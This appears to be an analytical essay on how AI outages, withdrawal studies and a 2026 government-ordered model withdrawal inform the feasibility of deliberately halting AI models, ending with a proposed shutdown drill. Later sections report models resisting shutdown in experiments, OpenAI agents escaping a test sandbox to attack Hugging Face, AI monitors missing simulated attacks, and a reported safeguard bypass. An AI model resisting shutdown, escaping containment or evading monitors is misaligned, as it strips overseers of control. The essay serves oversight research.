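None of the Italian studies shows how people did their work during the block. Oh and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, asked people to record how they worked without language models. They recruited frequent users, paid them about $48 each and asked them to avoid the models for four consecutive working days, writing a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The researchers interviewed them afterwards. They excluded one person who did not follow the rules. The remaining ten were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

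The participants wrote 200 diary entries, an average of exactly five a day each. The researchers had asked for at least that many, so the total does not show how often people missed their models, and the interviews are more informative.

Some participants put off work until they could use a model again, and one gave up tasks such as organising information. Others lowered their standards. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't need to be perfect. Participants also underestimated how long tasks would take, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Counting finished tasks would not show some of these effects, such as rougher emails.

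Participants were reluctant to ask colleagues for help, which they saw as a burden on the other person. When they did ask, some found people more helpful than a model. One student predicted that people would discuss things with each other more if the withdrawal lasted a year. That is only a guess, and four days was probably too short to show such an adaptation.

Participants also liked some effects of the withdrawal. They understood their work better when they had built the argument themselves, and felt more strongly that it was their own. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered most. Several realised that they had been handing central parts of their profession to a model.

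The participants were volunteers who knew when the study would end and could leave at any time. Someone who expects the model back on Friday can easily postpone a report and has little reason to learn a new way of working for four days. People facing an open-ended absence would probably postpone less and adapt more, but they would also run out of tasks that could wait. The participants also felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI, and this would be less of a problem if everyone lost it together.

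Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. The researchers chose frequent users, who presumably lose more from a withdrawal than most people. But those with the most to lose may not have volunteered, and one participant said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR had the same problem on a larger scale when it repeated its study of programmers. In the new experiment, which began in August 2025, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They therefore had to do about half of their work without AI, and a growing share of developers declined. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of those surveyed had also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that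 would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is only 10%. Losing developers who gain a lot from AI has the same effect, as does losing tasks that people start but do not finish by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

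In the data METR collected, AI reduced the time per task by 18% among returning developers and 4% among new ones. Both margins of error included no effect, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some of the refusals may be due to METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Studies that ask people to give up AI will tend to understate what people lose without it, because the most dependent people can decline to take part. The Italian block, like an outage, cut people off whether or not they agreed, although they could get around the block.

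### Whether the loss fades or grows

The effect of losing a model should shrink from week to week if people adapt, and grow if they depend on the model and work piles up. *Beyond Code* found that, compared with the last week before the block, Italian output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. The figures for the second and third weeks are not statistically significant, and the figure for the fourth is only marginally significant.

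The weekly figures don't show a clear trend in either direction. The first three weeks look like adaptation and the fourth like a relapse, but the fourth week included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday in 2023, and many Italians probably took the Monday off as well. Portugal also has a public holiday on that date, but France does not. *Beyond Code* adjusts for the number of working days in each country, which would not account for extra leave.

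A backlog should also lead to extra work once the model returns. To make up a loss of 6.4% over four weeks, about a quarter of a normal week's output, Italian developers would have had to produce 6.4% more than usual over the next four. They produced an estimated 0.7% less than usual, with a margin of error from about 6% below to 4% above. They probably did not catch up fully in that time, at least on public projects. Some of the missing work may not have been worth doing late. Open-source projects often have no deadline, so this is weak evidence about payroll offices or hospitals, where the work still has to be done.

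There is weak evidence of two effects that lasted beyond the block. Developers reviewed and discussed code 9.6% more after ChatGPT returned than before the block. *Beyond Code* suggests that the tool had freed up time for this, but they may also have been clearing a backlog. Novices' output was still 8.5% below its earlier level, which the paper interprets as lasting disruption. That result is only marginally significant, and the differences between experience groups after the block are not significant.

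For a typical developer in 2023, a month without ChatGPT seems to have meant a modest loss that neither disappeared nor built up. People used ChatGPT much less then. It was four months old when the block began, and GPT-4 had been out for just over two weeks. By the end of 2024, developers were using AI to help write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Programmers widely adopted coding agents only after that.

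Blocking a single assistant today might disrupt heavy users very little, because they would have many more alternatives than in 2023. If they had no alternative, a block would probably disrupt them more than it did then. Users' skills are also different now. In April 2023, anyone who had been on GitHub for more than four months had joined before ChatGPT existed. The student in the Korean study who was glad to have no coding assignment that week had never done one without it, and did not think she could.

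## What an outage can and cannot show about a deliberate halt

The people who run a model try to restore it during an outage, whereas in a deliberate halt somebody is trying to keep it off. Italy's block of ChatGPT was deliberate but left the model running everywhere else. Two other events came closer to a full halt. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for most of a day, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for almost three weeks.

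### OpenAI's shutdown of ChatGPT on 20 March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its servers that caused a surge in cancelled requests. ChatGPT kept user information in a cache and fetched it over shared connections. If a program cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and an unrelated request could pick it up. Most mix-ups produced an error, according to OpenAI. But if the leftover reply was the expected type of data, ChatGPT displayed it to the wrong person.

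OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because of a leak that exposed chat titles. The leak may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window.

The exposure lasted until 10 a.m., probably about when the shutdown took effect. According to the notices in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), converted to Pacific time, engineers had found the cause by 11:58 a.m. and were gradually releasing a fix by 1:12 p.m. ChatGPT was back at 2:14 p.m. without past conversations, and all users had access by 7:54 p.m. OpenAI later restored the conversations, except for a few hours of them that it could not recover. Its notices cover just over ten hours. Digital Trends (2023) counted nearly 12 hours, starting at 8 a.m., perhaps because the bug was already causing errors by then.

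The leak lasted about nine hours, so noticing it and deciding to act probably took much longer than switching the service off. A deliberate stop can also look like an accident in the records. In its notices, OpenAI labelled the event a "full outage" and wrote that it was investigating, without mentioning that it had taken ChatGPT down itself.

OpenAI had stopped a product rather than a model. Digital Trends reported that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also used an OpenAI model, was still answering quickly.

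### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of 12 June, in Eastern time. At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The models stayed up, and at about 5:30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

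The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order's practical effect a "global kill switch".

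The halt also covered copies on other companies' servers. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon's cloud business wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic later promised to restore Fable on Google Cloud and Microsoft, so both had evidently removed it too.

An outage ends when engineers repair a fault, but this halt lasted until officials agreed to end it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that two government bodies judged the first changes inadequate and that agency heads then gradually approved the later ones. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's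 own products on 1 July and was due to return to the other hosts later. The order stopped customers from using Fable, but Anthropic presumably kept running it privately to test the new safeguards.

### The differences point by point

| | Typical outage | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Lasting halt of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the stop | Nobody | OpenAI, until it has fixed the leak | The US government | A government or developer, perhaps against others' wishes |
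| What stops | Part of one company's service | One product | Customer access to two models on every host | Every running copy, and perhaps all use of the weights |
| How long it lasts | About an hour | About ten hours | 19 days | Months, years or permanently |
| Warning for users | None | None | Almost none | Possible if the danger is not immediate |
| Do users expect a return? | Yes, within hours | Yes, soon | Probably, but without a date | Perhaps not |
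| Do substitutes still run? | Usually | A few | Yes, including other Claude models | Not if the halt covers all similar models |
| Who works against it | Engineers, who try to end it | Nobody | Anthropic objects but complies | Possibly users, other governments, people with copies or the model itself |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, lists four forms of shutdown: withdrawing a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model or its data, and forbidding its return until an independent review approves it. The June order combined the first with something like the fourth, although government agencies did the reviewing. An outage resembles only the first two, and only in its immediate effects.

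Outage trackers are a poor source for studying deliberate halts. IsDown labelled the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most capable models "minor", both in the Amazon notice and in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The web-hosting company Netlify, whose customers could reach Fable through its software, reported on 13 June that their requests were failing. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify closed the incident two days later. A recovery time calculated from that entry would be two days, although Fable's halt lasted 19.

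### Whether worldwide failures prove that people can stop a model

One faulty update can disrupt ChatGPT around the world, which suggests that OpenAI could stop the model whenever it chose. That inference is largely right for a service that one company controls. A deliberate stop could probably be more complete than an outage, because most outages are partial and engineers are trying to keep as many requests working as possible. A company that wanted every request to fail could block traffic at the network edge, reject all logins and shut down the model servers at the same time.

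The June withdrawal is better evidence than any outage that such a stop can extend to partner hosts. It took less than five hours from the letter, even though several companies had to act. But those companies were known, had contracts, and had a legal reason to comply.

Nobody can send the same request to everyone who has downloaded a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that users reach through an interface the developer or another supplier controls, and describe the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for openly released models. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they suggest researching include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures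 would harm far more people than an outage at an AI company does.

Stopping every copy might not remove the danger, because other people and systems may already have acted on what the model produced, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. Another model may have the same abilities. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including several of its own older models and China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the attack code at issue in the June order. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but cybersecurity experts also wrote to the government that other leading models had the same weakness.

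Outages provide evidence only about the technical means of stopping a system, but someone must also have the authority to order a stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm, which two language models from different companies classified independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal authority for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and usually the technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

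The legal basis for the June order was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thought export law could plausibly cover a model's weights and perhaps some of its dangerous outputs, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic still obeyed within hours. If it had gone to court first, the technical ability to stop Fable quickly might have made little difference.

### Whether disruption makes a halt too costly

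The June order shows that the government was willing to stop a model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It is a counterexample to the claim, sometimes based on outages, that nobody would dare to halt a widely used model.

However, Fable had been public for only three days, and its users could return to an older Claude model. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed that earlier withdrawals also came soon after release, before other products depended on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people use a model and use it for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then have stronger reasons to oppose a halt. A government might be less willing to halt a model that hospitals had used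 for three years than one that had just been released.

The cost of a short outage is a poor guide to the cost of a long halt. Suppose a one-hour outage costs a team of 20 people ten hours of work. Six of those hours are a one-off cost of the surprise, such as lost drafts and time spent working out what has gone wrong. The other four are the cost of an hour without the model. Here are four estimates for a month of 160 working hours:

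- Multiplying the whole loss by 160 gives 1,600 hours.
- Counting the surprise only once gives 6 + 160 × 4, or 646 hours.
- If the team finds other ways to work and the average hourly cost falls to two, the total is 326 hours.
- If postponed work becomes urgent and the average hourly cost rises to 12, the total is 1,926 hours.

Someone who knew only that ten hours were lost in the outage could not tell which estimate was closest. An outage can overstate the disruption a halt would cause, because nobody has prepared for the outage, or understate it, because people can put off an hour's work. The same outage can do both for different users.

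Preparation can reduce both kinds of loss. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with customers whose work affects safety, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should state that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model. In some emergencies, a developer could keep serving a short list of essential customers, such as hospitals, and cut off the rest. This would be unsuitable if the model is dangerous no matter who uses it.

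Fallbacks can fail too. On 23 June, while Fable was still unavailable, an ordinary fault caused errors in several other Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Some people who had switched from Fable to another Claude model were probably affected.

Much of the pressure to end the June halt was commercial and political. Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Researchers signed open letters asking for the models' return, and members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal justification, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Prediction markets in mid-June put the chance of a return in the United States by 1 July at roughly 58–67%. Customers therefore had good reason to wait rather than rebuild their products around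 another model, so even this halt is weak evidence of how they would adapt to a permanent one.

### Whether outages matter if a model resists

No model is trying to stay on during an accidental outage, so researchers have to test resistance to shutdown separately, and their results so far are mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and told them partway through that asking for the next task would trigger a shutdown script. Some models resisted, but most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A team at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

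A model can also be hard to stop even if it doesn't resist shutdown, because its operators may not know that they need to stop it. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Perez reports that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down much earlier if it had known what they were doing.

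Axios reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent's reasoning looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detection is still unreliable. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and it missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Outages are much easier to detect because users complain within minutes, while a dangerous model may appear to its users to be working normally.

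Outages still show which controls an operator could use against a model that resists being halted. A model cannot resist once the machines running it have stopped, so it matters a lot whether it can interfere with the systems that stop them. In December 2024 OpenAI's engineers lost their usual means of control but could still block network access. In July 2026 an automatic deployment reinstalled a configuration that the engineers had just removed. An agent with permission to deploy software could do the same thing on purpose. Operators should therefore keep at least one way to stop a model that the model itself has no permission to change.

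### What a planned drill would measure

Writers on halting AI have mostly looked to other industries for examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts, while Perez examines escalators, chemical plants and railways. Some of these industries rehearse emergency stops, and AI companies could do the same in a planned shutdown drill. The time needed to halt a model has four parts:

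time to halt = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out + time to confirm

Accidental outages involve no decision to halt, so they are evidence mainly about the third part, the technical step. The faulty change of December 2024 reached all of OpenAI's clusters in 29 minutes. In June 2026, roughly a day passed between Amazon's warning and users losing access to Fable, and most of that time went on discussion and argument. Speeding up the technical step would have saved a few hours at most. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that noticing a problem and intervening must together take less time than the AI system needs to take the dangerous action. A day would often be too long for a fast-moving agent.

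A drill for one hosted model could work as follows:

1. The provider chooses a date at random and selects a random group of customers to lose access. It warns half of them a week earlier.
2. An executive gives the order through the normal chain of command, including to partner hosts, and staff record when each step happens.
3. Testers send requests to the model through every host, using the accounts of the customers who should have lost access, and count how many still get an answer.
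4. The model stays off for these customers long enough to see whether automated systems restore their access or their products switch to another copy.
5. Customers record the work they finish, postpone or abandon, and the provider compares them with customers who kept access.
6. The provider restores access in stages and times each one.

A company could run a drill that cuts off some customers with warning and others without. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the harm comes from surprise rather than from losing the model, which an accidental outage cannot show. Repeating the drill for an hour, a day and a week would show whether the harm per hour grows or shrinks as the halt goes on. Cutting off some customers does not prove that the company can stop the servers, so a separate test should shut the model down completely on a small group of machines with the usual controls unavailable.

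Drills would also test how people respond. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston and later died. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Engineers with permission to halt a model might hesitate similarly, especially if a false alarm would cost their company millions of dollars.

Sudden stops have their own risks. In a chemical plant, shutting equipment down in the wrong order can cause the leak that operators want to prevent. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them split between two systems. In a drill, staff could count such half-finished tasks and identify which agents need time to reach a safe stopping point.

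A drill also has limits as evidence. Customers would know that the model was coming back and could use rival models in the meantime. The provider would probably exempt hospitals and other essential users, although their losses matter most. An ordinary drill also wouldn't include a model that resists being halted, so researchers would have to study that in isolation.

### Whether anyone has run one

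No provider, customer or regulator appears to have published the results of a drill that switched off a widely used model. The closest government exercise took place in June 2024, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They spent four hours discussing a simulated security incident and did not shut down a real model. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise explored how the government and companies could share information about threats.

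After the agents' attacks in July 2026, OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But customers did not depend on the unreleased models, so the pauses did not test the hardest part of a halt.

Written procedures are also incomplete. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a full off-switch procedure covers slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model with notice and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. The paper found four companies that offered only part of this. Perez found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running. Only seven of 40 laws, policies and other governance documents contained binding requirements about stopping AI.

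The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would fill some of these gaps. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the government would verify. Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". But the bill does not explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a company might first use its full procedure in a real emergency.

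Providers could begin with models that they already plan to retire. OpenAI, for example, gives customers notice before it withdraws an old model. On the final day, a provider could time how long each host takes to stop serving the model, check whether any automated system brings it back, and ask customers what broke. Few customers would still depend on the model by then, so the exercise would cause little disruption while testing whether the provider can stop every hosted copy. It would be a weak test of how much customers depend on a model.
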